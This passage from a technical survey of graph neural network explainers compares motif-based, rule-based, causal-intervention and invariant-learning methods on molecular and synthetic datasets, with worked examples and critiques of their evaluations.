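*MotifExplainer* compares its method with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX and ReFine, another post-hoc explainer. The scores below measure sufficiency (lower is better) with about 70% of the edges left out. The PTC dataset records whether compounds cause cancer in rats, NCI1 records whether they act against cancer cells, and PROTEINS records whether a protein is an enzyme. IMDB contains networks of actors who appeared together.

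| Dataset | MotifExplainer | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.031 | 0.221 (ReFine) |
| PTC | 0.129 | 0.227 (SubgraphX) |
| NCI1 | 0.115 | 0.303 (SubgraphX) |
| PROTEINS | −0.030 | 0.021 (SubgraphX) |
| IMDB | 0.101 | 0.127 (ReFine) |

Keeping only the selected motifs lowers the predicted probability on MUTAG by about three percentage points on average. This is good evidence that the failure in the nitrobenzene example is not typical of that dataset.

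It is less clear whether the motifs are responsible for this result. The paper also tests a version that applies the same attention layer to single edges, which scores 0.166 on MUTAG. But the two versions also compute their embeddings differently, since the edge version averages the embeddings of an edge's two end nodes, whereas the motif version runs each motif through the network by itself.

The perfect accuracy on BA-2Motifs is even weaker evidence. A connected graph of 25 nodes has 24 edges if it has no cycles. A planted five-node cycle adds one edge and a planted house adds two, so the average would be 25.5 edges if the base graphs had no cycles. The paper reports an average of 25.48. Almost every cycle in the dataset must therefore belong to a planted motif, so the cycle rule isolates the accepted answer before the attention layer runs.

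Working with motifs makes explanation faster. On MUTAG, MotifExplainer takes 363 seconds to prepare, including motif extraction, and then 0.02 seconds per graph. GNNExplainer needs 24.3 seconds per graph and SubgraphX needs 96.7. PGExplainer is almost as fast as MotifExplainer per graph, at 0.03 seconds, but takes 740 seconds to train.

### Masking a fragment in place

Substructure masking, which Wu and colleagues presented in *Nature Communications* in 2023, hides one fragment of the molecule at a time and measures how much the prediction changes, so each motif is assessed in its context. The counting network shows why this can work better. Deleting the nitro group from nitrobenzene lowers the output from 0.92 to 0.12, while deleting the ring raises it to almost 1, so the nitro group is clearly what made the molecule look mutagenic to the network.

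Masking still tests whether a fragment is necessary for the prediction, so it can miss a nitro group when the molecule has a second one. Fragments can also be built into the network's design, as in the self-explaining network SEAL.

### MAGE and explanations of a whole class

MotifExplainer and substructure masking explain one molecule at a time, whereas MAGE explains a whole class. Two earlier class-level methods, XGNN and GNNInterpreter, generate new graphs that the network assigns to the class with high probability. XGNN adds one atom at a time and limits the number of bonds per atom. A ring isn't complete until its last bond closes, so building one atom by atom means passing through incomplete and often invalid structures. GNNInterpreter keeps each generated graph's embedding close to the dataset average, but this doesn't ensure valid chemistry either, and its graphs are often disconnected.

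MAGE, by Yu and Gao, builds its molecules from whole motifs. It cuts the dataset's molecules at their bridge bonds and learns attention weights much as MotifExplainer does. It then scores motif $p$ for class $r$ by

$$S_{pr} = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{k} \alpha_{pk} P_{kr}$$

where $\alpha_{pk}$ is the motif's weight in molecule $k$, $P_{kr}$ is the probability of class $r$ for that molecule, and $n_p$ is the number of molecules that contain the motif. Suppose a nitro group has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in two molecules with mutagenic probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Its mutagenic score is (0.54 + 0.20)/2 = 0.37, and its non-mutagenic score is 0.13. MAGE keeps the motifs that score above a chosen threshold for each class.

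MAGE then trains a generator to assemble the motifs. It turns each training molecule into a tree whose nodes are the selected motifs and any leftover bonds. One part of the generator learns to rebuild this tree node by node, predicting at each step whether to add another node and which one. Another part selects the molecule with the highest probability for the class from those that fit the tree. To produce a new explanation, MAGE decodes a random vector into a tree and then into a molecule.

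All of MAGE's molecules were chemically valid on all six datasets. On Mutagenicity, 29.5% of XGNN's molecules and 16% of GNNInterpreter's were valid, averaged over the two classes. MAGE's higher validity helps chemists read the results, but it follows largely from assembling molecules from valid pieces and doesn't show that the network relies on those pieces.

The other measure, average class probability, differs little between the methods. On Mutagenicity it was 0.996 for MAGE, 0.941 for XGNN and 0.924 for GNNInterpreter. A simpler version of MAGE, which keeps every motif that gets a class probability above 0.9 when given to the network on its own, reached 0.989. Yu and Gao write that the full method beats this version on every class, but their table shows one exception, in the AIDS dataset.

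Lu and colleagues object to maximising class probability at all. The network is less confident about graphs it has only partly learned to recognise, so an explanation chosen for maximum confidence will probably not represent them. A class may also contain several distinct patterns, in which case one explanation isn't enough.

### Whether the displayed rule predicts the network's output

Some class-level explainers combine subgraphs into logical rules, such as "a molecule is mutagenic if it contains a nitro group and a carbon ring". GLGExplainer and GraphTrail first learn abstract concepts, then find a formula over these concepts that reproduces the network's predictions. They then show the user a representative subgraph for each concept. In *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that such methods measure fidelity using the concepts, which the user never sees. The displayed subgraphs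 may not capture those concepts well.

Their alternative, data-grounded fidelity, applies the rule as displayed. It checks which of the displayed subgraphs each test graph contains, then evaluates each class's rule. A prediction counts as correct only if exactly one class's rule is satisfied and the network predicted that class. The score weights the classes to correct for imbalance. BBBP, one of the datasets below, records whether molecules cross the blood–brain barrier.

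| Explainer and dataset | Fidelity with concepts | Fidelity with displayed subgraphs |
|---|---|---|
| GLGExplainer, Mutagenicity | 62.2% | 39.0% |
| GLGExplainer, NCI1 | 58.1% | 9.6% |
| GraphTrail, Mutagenicity | 73.9% | 65.9% |
| GraphTrail, BBBP | 97.2% | 50.0% |

GraphTrail's 50% on BBBP is no better than always giving the same answer. Its displayed subgraphs were chemically invalid and matched no molecule, so every molecule fell into the default class. This is partly due to a programming error, which the GraphTrail team acknowledged. The code attaches atom types to the wrong nodes when it draws the subgraphs. The error makes the drop weaker evidence against rule-based explanation in general, but it supports the objection to the old metric, which was 97.2% despite the error. Geng and colleagues overstate the problem on Mutagenicity, where their introduction describes all of GraphTrail's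 subgraphs as invalid but a later table lists 61.9% as valid.

LogicXGNN, their own method, starts from neighbourhoods that occur in the training graphs. It groups nodes by the shape of the surrounding region the network can use and by whether a few key embedding values exceed a threshold. Decision trees then combine these groups into rules and translate them into conditions on atoms and bonds. LogicXGNN scores 81.4% on Mutagenicity and 85.3% on BBBP under the new metric.

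The comparison somewhat favours LogicXGNN. An exact subgraph match or a more general rule about atom types can satisfy its conditions, whereas only exact matches count for the other methods. Geng and colleagues also report LogicXGNN's best result across several tree depths but run the other methods with default settings. They did not test MAGE, because it generates example molecules without stating a rule. The objection mostly does not apply to MotifExplainer, because its fidelity scores come from rerunning the network on the subgraph it displays.

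### How much of a class the motifs cover

In *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Saha and Bandyopadhyay (2026) measure whether a set of explanations represents the whole class. They embed each explanation and every graph that the network assigns to the class. Coverage is the share of those graphs that lie within distance $r$ of at least one explanation.

They connect coverage to what they call sufficiency risk. This is the average squared error that remains when one predicts the network's score for a graph knowing only which explanation, if any, the graph matches. If $D$ is the distance to the nearest explanation and $L$ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the embedding, then

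$$\text{risk} \;\le\; L^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[D^2\, \mathbf{1}\{D \le r\}\big] + \tfrac{1}{4}\big(1-\text{Coverage}(r)\big)$$

The network's scores for a covered graph and its nearest explanation can differ by at most $LD$, which gives the first term. For an uncovered graph, we know only that the score lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4. Counting a graph as covered therefore tightens the bound when $L^2D^2$ is below 1/4, so the best radius is $r = 1/(2L)$. In practice, Saha and Bandyopadhyay use a version based on angles, which doesn't depend on the scale of the embeddings.

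With two classes, the certificate is weaker than it looks. The network assigns a graph to the class with the higher probability, so every score lies between 0.5 and 1, and the variance of such scores can't exceed 1/16 even without explanations. The term for uncovered graphs alone reaches 1/16 when coverage is 75%, so at lower coverage the certificate adds nothing to this limit. The guarantee also has to extend from distance-based matches to the network's true, unobservable use of the motifs. This requires an independence assumption that is hard to accept, because the matches and the network's score both come from the same embedding.

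Coverage is still useful as a description. Saha and Bandyopadhyay generated ten explanations per class with each of three explainers, including PAGE, which takes its patterns from real graphs. For the mutagenic class of an older MUTAG set of 188 molecules, GNNInterpreter's explanations had a higher class probability than XGNN's, 0.987 against 0.966. But their coverage was 0.411, compared with 0.773 for XGNN and 0.778 for PAGE, and the margin of error was 0.117.

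Two further metrics describe how the explanations reach this coverage. Greedy Gain Area is the average coverage after each step when explanations are added one at a time, with each chosen to cover the most new graphs. Overlap measures how often the explanations cover the same graphs, from 0 for no repetition to 9 for a set of ten that all cover the same ones. On one IMDB class, PAGE reached a coverage of 0.996 with an overlap of 9, so a single explanation would have covered just as much.

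These metrics work entirely in the network's embedding space, where a graph can lie close to real molecules without being a possible molecule itself. Given Geng and colleagues' objection, we would expect this limitation. XGNN's coverage was high on the small MUTAG set, although most of the molecules it generated in Yu and Gao's Mutagenicity experiment were invalid. Saha and Bandyopadhyay did not test MAGE, whose molecules are always valid.

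One of their synthetic experiments also reveals reasoning that an explainer can't show if it can only point to motifs present in the graph. Each of four classes had its own planted shape, and for each class they compared five examples of the correct shape with five random graphs. In one class, the random graphs got a higher class probability but much lower coverage. The network also assigned random graphs of another type to this class with high confidence. Saha and Bandyopadhyay concluded that the network chose this class whenever it found none of the other three shapes.

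## Third view: choose the subgraph whose removal or retention changes the network's output

Supporters of the third view select parts of the graph by their effect on the network's output, because a motif that a chemist recognises may have had no influence on the prediction. The explainer changes the input, reruns the network and measures how much the output changes. "Causal" here refers to what affects the trained network's output, not to cause and effect in chemistry.

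A trained network returns the same output whenever it receives the same graph. A researcher can therefore run it on a molecule with and without a particular bond, and the difference between the two outputs is the exact effect of deleting that bond. Researchers can rarely measure effects in nature this directly. A doctor who gives a patient a drug can't also see how the same patient would have fared without it, so medical researchers have to estimate the drug's effect from groups of patients.

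In causal theory, such a change is called an intervention, written $do(\cdot)$. The researcher sets a variable to a chosen value instead of looking for cases where it already has that value. *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines the causal effect of a subgraph as the difference between two interventions, one that gives the network the subgraph and one that gives it an uninformative reference.

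GNNExplainer also alters the input and reruns the network, so the distinction between free search and causal explanation isn't sharp. The main difference is that causal explainers compare the network's outputs with and without a part of the graph. They can't try every combination of bonds, so the explanation depends heavily on which ones they try.

### Gem: remove one edge at a time

Gem, which Lin, Lan and Li (2021), in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced, makes the simplest comparison. It borrows from Granger causality, a statistical test for time series. As *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks* (2025) explains, one series Granger-causes another if its past values improve the forecast of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. A molecule has no past, so Gem keeps only the idea of predicting with and without a piece of information. The contribution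 of edge $e$ is

$$\Delta_e = \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(G \setminus e)\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(G)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss function that trained the network and $y$ is the correct label. Granger's test works on observed data, whereas Gem deletes the edge and reruns the network. In that respect Gem is more causal than the test it is named after.

Gem computes the loss using the correct label, which makes its ranking misleading when the network is wrong. Suppose the network gives a molecule a 0.92 probability of being mutagenic, and deleting one bond lowers this to 0.12. If the molecule is mutagenic, the loss rises from 0.08 to 2.12, so the bond's contribution is 2.04. If the molecule is harmless, the same deletion lowers the loss from 2.53 to 0.13, so the contribution is −2.40 and Gem ranks the bond that produced the mistake near the bottom.

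Gem sorts the edges by contribution and keeps the top $K$. Lin and colleagues concede that the contributions aren't independent, and they add rules about the graph to compensate. On MUTAG, they require the edges to be connected, because they expect the explanation to be a functional group. They drop this rule for graphs of cells in tissue samples, where an explanation may consist of separate clusters. They then train a second network to reproduce the results, so Gem takes only 0.5 milliseconds per explanation on BA-Shapes, compared with 6.7 for PGExplainer and 265 for GNNExplainer.

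The benefit for the explanations themselves is less clear. Lin and colleagues measured how often the selected edges alone preserve the prediction. With five edges on BA-Shapes, Gem scored 93.4% and GNNExplainer 82.4%. On the whole MUTAG test set, Gem scored slightly lower than GNNExplainer with 15 edges (66.3% against 67.1%) and slightly higher with 30 (83.4% against 80.9%).

### Two nitro groups

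Single deletions fail when the graph contains a backup, such as the bromine atom in the SubgraphX example. Suppose the backup is a second nitro group and the output is again 0.10 with neither group, 0.90 with either one and 0.92 with both. Gem then assigns almost no contribution to any bond, although the two groups together account for nearly the whole prediction.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by building the explanation up from nothing. Their method, RC-Explainer (for "reinforced causal"), adds one edge at a time and measures its effect given the edges already chosen:

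$$A(e_k \mid G_{k-1}) = p(\hat{y} \mid G)\,\log \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid G_{k-1} \cup \{e_k\})}{p(\hat{y} \mid G_{k-1})}$$

Here $G_{k-1}$ is the subgraph so far and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. The reward for adding an edge is this effect plus 1 if the model assigns the new subgraph to $\hat{y}$, or minus 1 if it doesn't. A policy network trained on these rewards across many graphs learns which edge to add next, so it doesn't have to test every candidate edge on a new molecule.

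If we treat each nitro group as a single step, the first group in the example has an effect of 0.92 × log(0.90/0.10) = 2.02, and the second has an effect of 0.92 × log(0.92/0.90) = 0.02. RC-Explainer will find one group easily, but the other's effect is barely distinguishable from that of an irrelevant bond. This matters because Wang and colleagues observed that their method picks edges at random once it has selected the most influential ones.

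In one molecule, RC-Explainer highlighted two nitro groups, while the rival methods found at most one. It first chose a nitrogen–oxygen bond from each group and then completed both. This is a single example, and one group may not have fully substituted for the other in the network's prediction. In an example from the same paper, adding a second nitrogen–oxygen bond raised the predicted probability of mutagenicity from 0.72 to 0.95.

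RC-Explainer preserved the predicted class for 98.6% of the Mutagenicity molecules using only 10% of the edges, against 86.8% for the best rival and 60.7% for GNNExplainer. Its reward includes a bonus for this outcome, so a high score is expected. Wang and colleagues also compared explanations of the trained network with explanations of an untrained one, since a method that describes the network should produce different explanations for the two. The correlation was 0.248 for RC-Explainer and 0.124 for GNNExplainer (lower is better), so on this test RC-Explainer was less sensitive than GNNExplainer to the network it was explaining.

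### OrphicX and causal factors in a latent space

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2022) designed *OrphicX* in response to the same criticism of Gem, that edges in a graph depend on each other. OrphicX intervenes on a compressed description of the graph rather than on its edges. An auto-encoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, turns each graph into latent features. OrphicX divides these into a causal part $Z_c$ and a spurious part $Z_s$, and trains the causal part to have as much influence as possible on the prediction.

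Node attributes complicate the measurement because they affect both the structure of the graph and the network's output. OrphicX corrects for this with the backdoor adjustment, a standard formula in causal inference:

$$P(y \mid do(Z_c)) = \sum_X P(y \mid Z_c, X)\,P(X)$$

The formula averages over the attributes $X$ as they occur in the whole dataset, not as they occur alongside $Z_c$. Suppose that graphs with a certain latent feature have an average mutagenic probability of 0.9 if they contain oxygen and 0.3 if they don't, and that 80% of the graphs with this feature contain oxygen but only 20% of all graphs do. The plain average for graphs with the feature is 0.78, while the adjusted value is 0.42. The difference of 0.36 is due to the oxygen.

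A decoder turns $Z_c$ into an edge mask, which is the explanation. Other terms in the loss keep the mask small and the output on the masked graph close to the original. In the molecule with two nitro groups, showing one group already satisfies both terms, so only the influence term could favour showing the second.

To compute the adjustment, OrphicX combines the structure of one graph with the attributes of another. For molecules, this could put an oxygen atom in place of a carbon with four bonds, and the network's output for such a graph may mean little.

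### CF²: sufficient and necessary at once

CF², the method in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, handles redundancy better because it tests what the explanation leaves behind. The name stands for "counterfactual and factual". Let $A$ be the matrix of edges, $X$ the node features, and $M$ and $F$ the masks that select from each. The factual condition is that the selected part alone gets the same prediction:

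$$\arg\max_c P(c \mid A \odot M,\; X \odot F) = \hat{y}$$

The counterfactual condition is that the rest of the graph gets a different one:

$$\arg\max_c P(c \mid A - A \odot M,\; X - X \odot F) \neq \hat{y}$$

CF² looks for the smallest masks that meet both conditions. Gradient descent can't handle yes-or-no conditions, so the method replaces them with penalties. Write $p_S$ for the network's probabilities on the selected part, $p_R$ for those on the rest, and $\hat{y}_s$ for the most probable class other than $\hat{y}$. Then

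$$L_f = \max\big(0,\; \gamma + p_S(\hat{y}_s) - p_S(\hat{y})\big), \qquad L_c = \max\big(0,\; \gamma + p_R(\hat{y}) - p_R(\hat{y}_s)\big)$$

and CF² minimises

$$\|M\|_1 + \|F\|_1 + \lambda\big(\alpha L_f + (1-\alpha) L_c\big)$$

The margin $\gamma$ is 0.5, so each condition has to hold by a clear distance. The paper sets $\alpha$ to 0.6, which slightly favours sufficiency.

In the redundant molecule, selecting one nitro group gives $L_f = 0$, because that group alone produces an output of 0.90. But the rest of the molecule also produces 0.90, so $L_c$ = 0.5 + 0.90 − 0.10 = 1.3. The total penalty is 0.4 × 1.3 × $\lambda$, or 520 with the paper's mutagenicity setting of $\lambda$ = 1,000. Selecting both groups adds a few edges but removes the penalty, so CF² returns both.

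The paper also uses the factual condition to calculate the probability of sufficiency (PS) and the counterfactual condition to calculate the probability of necessity (PN). Their harmonic mean, $2 \cdot PN \cdot PS/(PN + PS)$, is low if either is low. The table gives percentages for 2,301 molecules whose labels match the presence or absence of a nitro group on a benzene ring. F1 combines precision and recall, both measured against the accepted answer. CF-GNNExplainer searches only for deletions that change the prediction.

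| Explainer | PN | PS | Harmonic mean | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 97.4 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 72.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 71.8 | 97.4 | 82.7 | 68.9 |
| Gem | 83.0 | 76.4 | 79.6 | 54.7 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 96.3 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 47.4 |

CF² has the best harmonic mean of PN and PS on all the datasets, though it also optimises the quantities being scored. An arithmetic error accounts for most of its lead over GNNExplainer in explanations by node features on CiteSeer, a network of scientific papers. The paper reports a harmonic mean of 72.8 for GNNExplainer, but the PN and PS values printed beside it (71.6 and 99.5) give 83.3, just below the 83.6 of CF².

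The paper argues that its scores can substitute for a known right answer where none exists. On each of three datasets, the harmonic mean ranked the explainers in the same order as F1, a correlation of 1.00. This is weaker evidence than it looks because only four explainers were ranked, and two random rankings of four items agree perfectly one time in 24. The three datasets are also hardly independent tests, since the same four methods appear in each. When the harmonic mean is compared with plain accuracy, one pair of methods swaps places on two of the datasets, and the rank correlation there falls to 0.66 or 0.79, depending on the measure.

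### Either group or both

The explanation from CF² doesn't show whether the network needs both nitro groups to predict "mutagenic" or whether either one is enough, because CF² would return both groups in each case. The next table compares the two cases, again treating each group as a unit. The network that needs both groups outputs 0.92 when both are present and 0.10 otherwise.

| Measurement | Either group suffices | Both groups needed |
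|---|---|---|
| Gem: effect of removing one group | 0.02 | 2.22 |
| RC-Explainer: effect of the first group added, then the second | 2.02, then 0.02 | 0, then 2.04 |
| Shapley value of each group | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction | one group | both groups |
| Smallest deletion that changes the prediction | both groups | one group |
| CF² | both groups | both groups |

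Suppose two groups of edges affect the network's output. In the first case, either group is enough to produce the output, and in the second, both are needed. Gem measures the effect of removing a group, so it fails in the first case, where removing either one changes nothing, but works in the second. RC-Explainer measures the effect of adding groups in sequence, so it has trouble in the second case, where whichever group is added first has no effect. SubgraphX uses the Shapley value, which is nonzero for both groups but doesn't distinguish the two cases because it is the same in each.

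Running the factual and counterfactual searches separately and comparing their results does distinguish the cases. The thesis *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) treats them as different problems. Most explainers retrieve a relevant subgraph, whereas a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the graph that alters the prediction. CF² merges the two searches, which produces a more complete subgraph but loses the information about how its parts combine.

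### Counterfactuals that survive small changes

The smallest change that flips a prediction may depend on accidental details of one graph. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), by Bajaj and colleagues, addresses this with RCExplainer, which is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' RC-Explainer and does not use reinforcement learning. The method first approximates the network's decisions by regions with linear boundaries, each covering many graphs. Another neural network then uses these boundaries to select a small set of edges. Because many graphs share a boundary, slight noise in one of them should not change its explanation much.

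In *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) require subgraphs that are both factual and counterfactual, and that are guaranteed to remain so when up to a set number of edges elsewhere are added or removed. They prove that checking this is tractable for some versions of the problem and co-NP-hard for others, so an efficient exact check for every case is unlikely to exist.

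### Impossible molecules

All these comparisons assume that the altered graph is a fair test. Deleting a single nitrogen–oxygen bond leaves a loose oxygen atom, which makes the graph out-of-distribution. The measured effect is still exact, but the loose atom may have caused it rather than the missing bond.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give an example. To explain why a network classified a picture as surfing, RC-Explainer first selected "surfboard on water", which was nearly enough by itself, and then added the disconnected "footprint on sand". Wang and colleagues suspect that such additions push the input outside the training distribution and cause the steep drop in accuracy as explanations grow from 10% to 20% of the edges.

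Recent counterfactual methods no longer rely on deletion alone. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) presents XPlore, which can also insert edges and change node features. Earlier methods multiply the existing edges by a mask, so a missing edge stays at zero whatever the mask's value. XPlore instead initializes the mask itself with the existing edges, so gradient descent can raise the entry for a missing edge high enough to create it.

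Some predictions can't be explained properly without adding edges. For example, deleting edges from a tree can't create a cycle. On a dataset of trees and cycles, CF-GNNExplainer changed the prediction for 50% of the graphs and XPlore for 100%. When De Sanctis and colleagues plotted the results for one of the trees, XPlore's altered graph lay among the real cycles, while CF-GNNExplainer's still lay among the trees even though the prediction had changed.

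On MUTAG, *Beyond Edge Deletion* reports that XPlore changed 67.6% of the predictions, CF-GNNExplainer changed 10.1% and CF² changed none. The result for CF² is hard to reconcile with the necessity of 97.4% reported in its own paper, but the two tests used different networks and different data. The percentages in *Beyond Edge Deletion* are multiples of 1/188, which suggests that it used the older set of 188 molecules.

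XPlore's figure should also be read with caution, because it falls to 45.7% without changes to node features, and for molecules those changes may have no chemical meaning. XPlore multiplies each feature by a number. If the features encode an atom's element as a single 1 among zeros, multiplication can change carbon's 1 to 1.3 but can't turn the carbon into nitrogen. Insertion makes realistic alternatives possible, but De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't enforce chemical rules and that out-of-distribution effects persist.

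A high success rate can also come from making large changes, and XPlore generally makes many. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that another method, GCFExplainer, changed every prediction on two text datasets, but its explanations were about four times as large as those of the paper's own method. The paper therefore also tests minimality, meaning whether the original prediction stays the same when only some of the edits are made. A counterfactual that breaks both nitro groups passes because breaking only one changes nothing, but it would fail if it also deleted an unrelated bond, since the prediction would change without that deletion.

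### An effect on the output is not an effect in the world

Better interventions would still show only what the network does. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) describes models that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients did better because the training hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Deleting "asthma" from a patient's record would raise the predicted risk. This causal effect on the model's output is real, but a doctor who concluded from it that asthma protects against pneumonia would be dangerously wrong.

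Mesinovic and colleagues warn of "causal-washing", the use of causal vocabulary without supporting evidence. They propose distinguishing methods inspired by causal ideas from validated discoveries. For a mutagenicity network, validation would mean testing compounds on bacteria, and rerunning the network cannot replace those tests. Finding causes of the label in the data is a separate problem, which some researchers address by changing how they train the network.

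Papers on causal explainers sometimes blur this distinction. Wang and colleagues criticise other methods for highlighting trees when a network classifies a scene as a street, arguing that trees only tend to appear near streets. But if the network relied on the trees, highlighting them was as faithful as highlighting the bromine in the first section's example.

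## Fourth view: train the network to rely on a subgraph with a stable link to the label

A faithful explanation that highlights bromine helps someone audit the network, but a chemist can't learn from it what makes molecules mutagenic. Researchers who hold the fourth view think the network itself should change, so they train it to use a part of the graph that still predicts the label when the rest of the graph changes, and they show that part as the explanation. In this view, calling a subgraph "causal" means that it determines the label in the data, rather than a trained network's output.

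In *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021) call such a feature a shortcut. A network that relies on bromine stays accurate as long as bromine mostly occurs in mutagenic molecules, but it will misclassify harmless molecules that contain bromine. Attention layers don't prevent a network from relying on shortcuts, because they learn to focus on whatever lowers the training error.

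### Causal part, spurious part and label

*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that every graph consists of a causal part $C$ and a separate, spurious part $S$. Apart from random noise, $C$ alone determines the label $Y$. In a causal diagram, arrows run from $C$ and $S$ to the graph and from $C$ to $Y$, but not from $S$ to $Y$.

The label can still correlate with $S$, because $C$ may influence $S$ or both may depend on the environment, meaning the circumstances of data collection. If one laboratory mostly tests nitro compounds that also contain bromine, bromine will predict mutagenicity in that laboratory's data. In this model, $S$ must add no information about $Y$ once $C$ is known ($Y \perp S \mid C$). The probability of the label given $C$ should therefore be the same in every environment, while the probability given $S$ may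 vary.

Some graphs can't be divided this way. Wu and colleagues imagine graphs that each contain several copies of one motif, with the type of motif as the label. If house motifs are always arranged in a ring and cycle motifs are always arranged in a line, the arrangement is a shortcut. An extractor can't separate the arrangement from the motifs, because any set of edges that contains the arrangement also contains pieces of the motifs.

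### Spurious-Motif and its bias parameter

To test their method, Wu and colleagues built Spurious-Motif, a set of 18,000 graphs. Each graph has a motif (cycle, house or crane) attached to a base (tree, ladder or wheel), and the motif determines the label. In the training set, each motif has one matching base, and the bias parameter $b$ sets how often they appear together:

$$P(S) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if the base matches the motif} \\ (1-b)/2 & \text{for each of the other two bases} \end{cases}$$

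With $b = 0.9$, 90% of the houses sit on ladders, 5% on trees and 5% on wheels. A network that uses only the base would classify 90% of such graphs correctly. In the test set, motifs and bases are paired at random, so the same network would be right only a third of the time.

The test graphs are also much larger, averaging 89 nodes compared with 25 in training, so a drop in accuracy may be due to the change in size as well as the change in pairing.

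### DIR: swap the rest of the graph

Wu and colleagues' method, DIR (discovering invariant rationales), is a self-explaining network. Its extractor scores each edge from the vectors of its two endpoint nodes, keeps a fixed fraction of the edges as its estimate of the causal part, and treats the rest as spurious.

DIR then pairs each selected part with remainders from other graphs, while keeping the label of the graph that supplied the selected part. One classifier makes a prediction $\hat{y}_c$ from the selected part, and another makes a prediction $\hat{y}_s$ from the remainder. DIR multiplies them, after squeezing the second into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

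$$\hat{y} = \hat{y}_c \odot \sigma(\hat{y}_s)$$

DIR combines predictions instead of joining the pieces into a new graph, so it never constructs an impossible molecule. The multiplication also changes which graphs matter most in training. When a house comes with a ladder, the remainder already suggests "house", so the loss is small and the main classifier learns little. If it comes with a wheel instead, the remainder suggests "crane", so the loss is larger and the main classifier has to rely on the house.

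Let $R(s)$ be the risk, meaning the average loss over the training graphs, when remainder $s$ replaces each graph's own. DIR minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_s[R(s)] + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_s[R(s)]$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second penalises predictions whose accuracy depends on the remainder. The classifier for the remainder trains on a separate loss that doesn't affect the extractor. After training, DIR predicts from the selected part alone.

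Suppose the extractor could select either the nitro group or the bromine. If it selects the bromine, the nitro groups stay in the remainders, so the joint prediction depends heavily on which remainder it receives. The risks with three different remainders might be:

| Selected part | Risks | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro group | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Bromine | 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

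The two candidates have the same average, but with $\lambda = 1$ the total is 0.40 for the nitro group and 0.46 for the bromine. The nitro group's advantage depends on $\lambda$, which Wu and colleagues set separately for each dataset. It would be 0.0006 with their value for Spurious-Motif (0.01) and 6 with their value for Graph-SST2 (100).

### DIR's results

The table gives the percentage of Spurious-Motif test graphs that each network classified correctly. With three classes, guessing would score 33.3%.

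| Training method | Balanced | $b=0.5$ | $b=0.7$ | $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.0 | 39.7 | 38.9 | 33.6 |
| DIR without the variance term | 45.9 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 37.1 |
| DIR | 47.0 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Under the strongest bias, ordinary training does no better than guessing, and DIR's accuracy is about six points higher. More than half of this gain remains without the variance term. But DIR reaches only 47% accuracy even when the training data contain no bias, so shortcuts can't be the main source of its errors. The larger test graphs are a more likely cause.

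Keeping a fixed fraction of the edges makes this worse. On Spurious-Motif, DIR keeps 25%, or about 33 edges in an average test graph. A house has only six, so most of the explanation would come from the base even if DIR ranked the edges perfectly. Its ranking is also far from perfect. When $b = 0.9$, about one of its five highest-ranked edges belongs to the motif (a precision of 0.192), though the best rival does worse (0.148).

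Wu and colleagues decided when to stop training on Spurious-Motif by checking accuracy on a validation set without the bias, which a user with only biased data wouldn't have. They did this for every method, so the comparison is fair, but the scores may overstate what DIR can do with biased data alone.

On real data, DIR's largest gain was on MNIST-75sp, a set of handwritten digits turned into graphs, with random noise added to the test graphs. It scored 20.4% there, against 12.7% for ordinary training. The gains were smaller on the other two datasets. On Molhiv, where the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV replication, DIR scored 77.1 and ordinary training 76.2, on a scale where guessing gives 50. The parts of the molecules that DIR discarded scored 51.1 on their own, so DIR had put nearly all the useful information into the selected parts. On Graph-SST2, where the task is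 to predict a review's sentiment, the discarded words alone gave 81.1% accuracy, almost as high as the 83.3% from the selected words.

One reason may be that a review often expresses its sentiment more than once, while DIR's theory guarantees the right answer only if exactly one subgraph qualifies as $C$. A molecule with two nitro groups could violate this condition too. Wu and colleagues would prefer the smallest qualifying subgraph, but finding it is NP-hard, so they fix the size instead. DIR may also fail on a new kind of base, because it swaps in only remainders from the training set.

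### CAL and the backdoor adjustment

Sui and colleagues' method, CAL (causal attention learning), gives every node and edge one weight for the causal part of the graph and another for the "trivial" part, rather than assigning it wholly to one. The two weights add up to 1. The model is trained to predict the label from the causal part and to give every class the same probability when it uses the trivial part.

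CAL then combines each causal part with trivial parts from other graphs and requires the combination to predict the original label. This approximates the backdoor adjustment, the formula that OrphicX uses for node attributes, with the shortcut $s$ in their place:

$$P(Y \mid do(C)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid C, s)\,P(s)$$

As in OrphicX, the average uses frequencies in the whole dataset, so CAL also has to recognise the nitro group alongside chains and other structures, even if most nitro groups come with carbon rings. It combines vectors rather than atoms, so it too avoids constructing impossible molecules.

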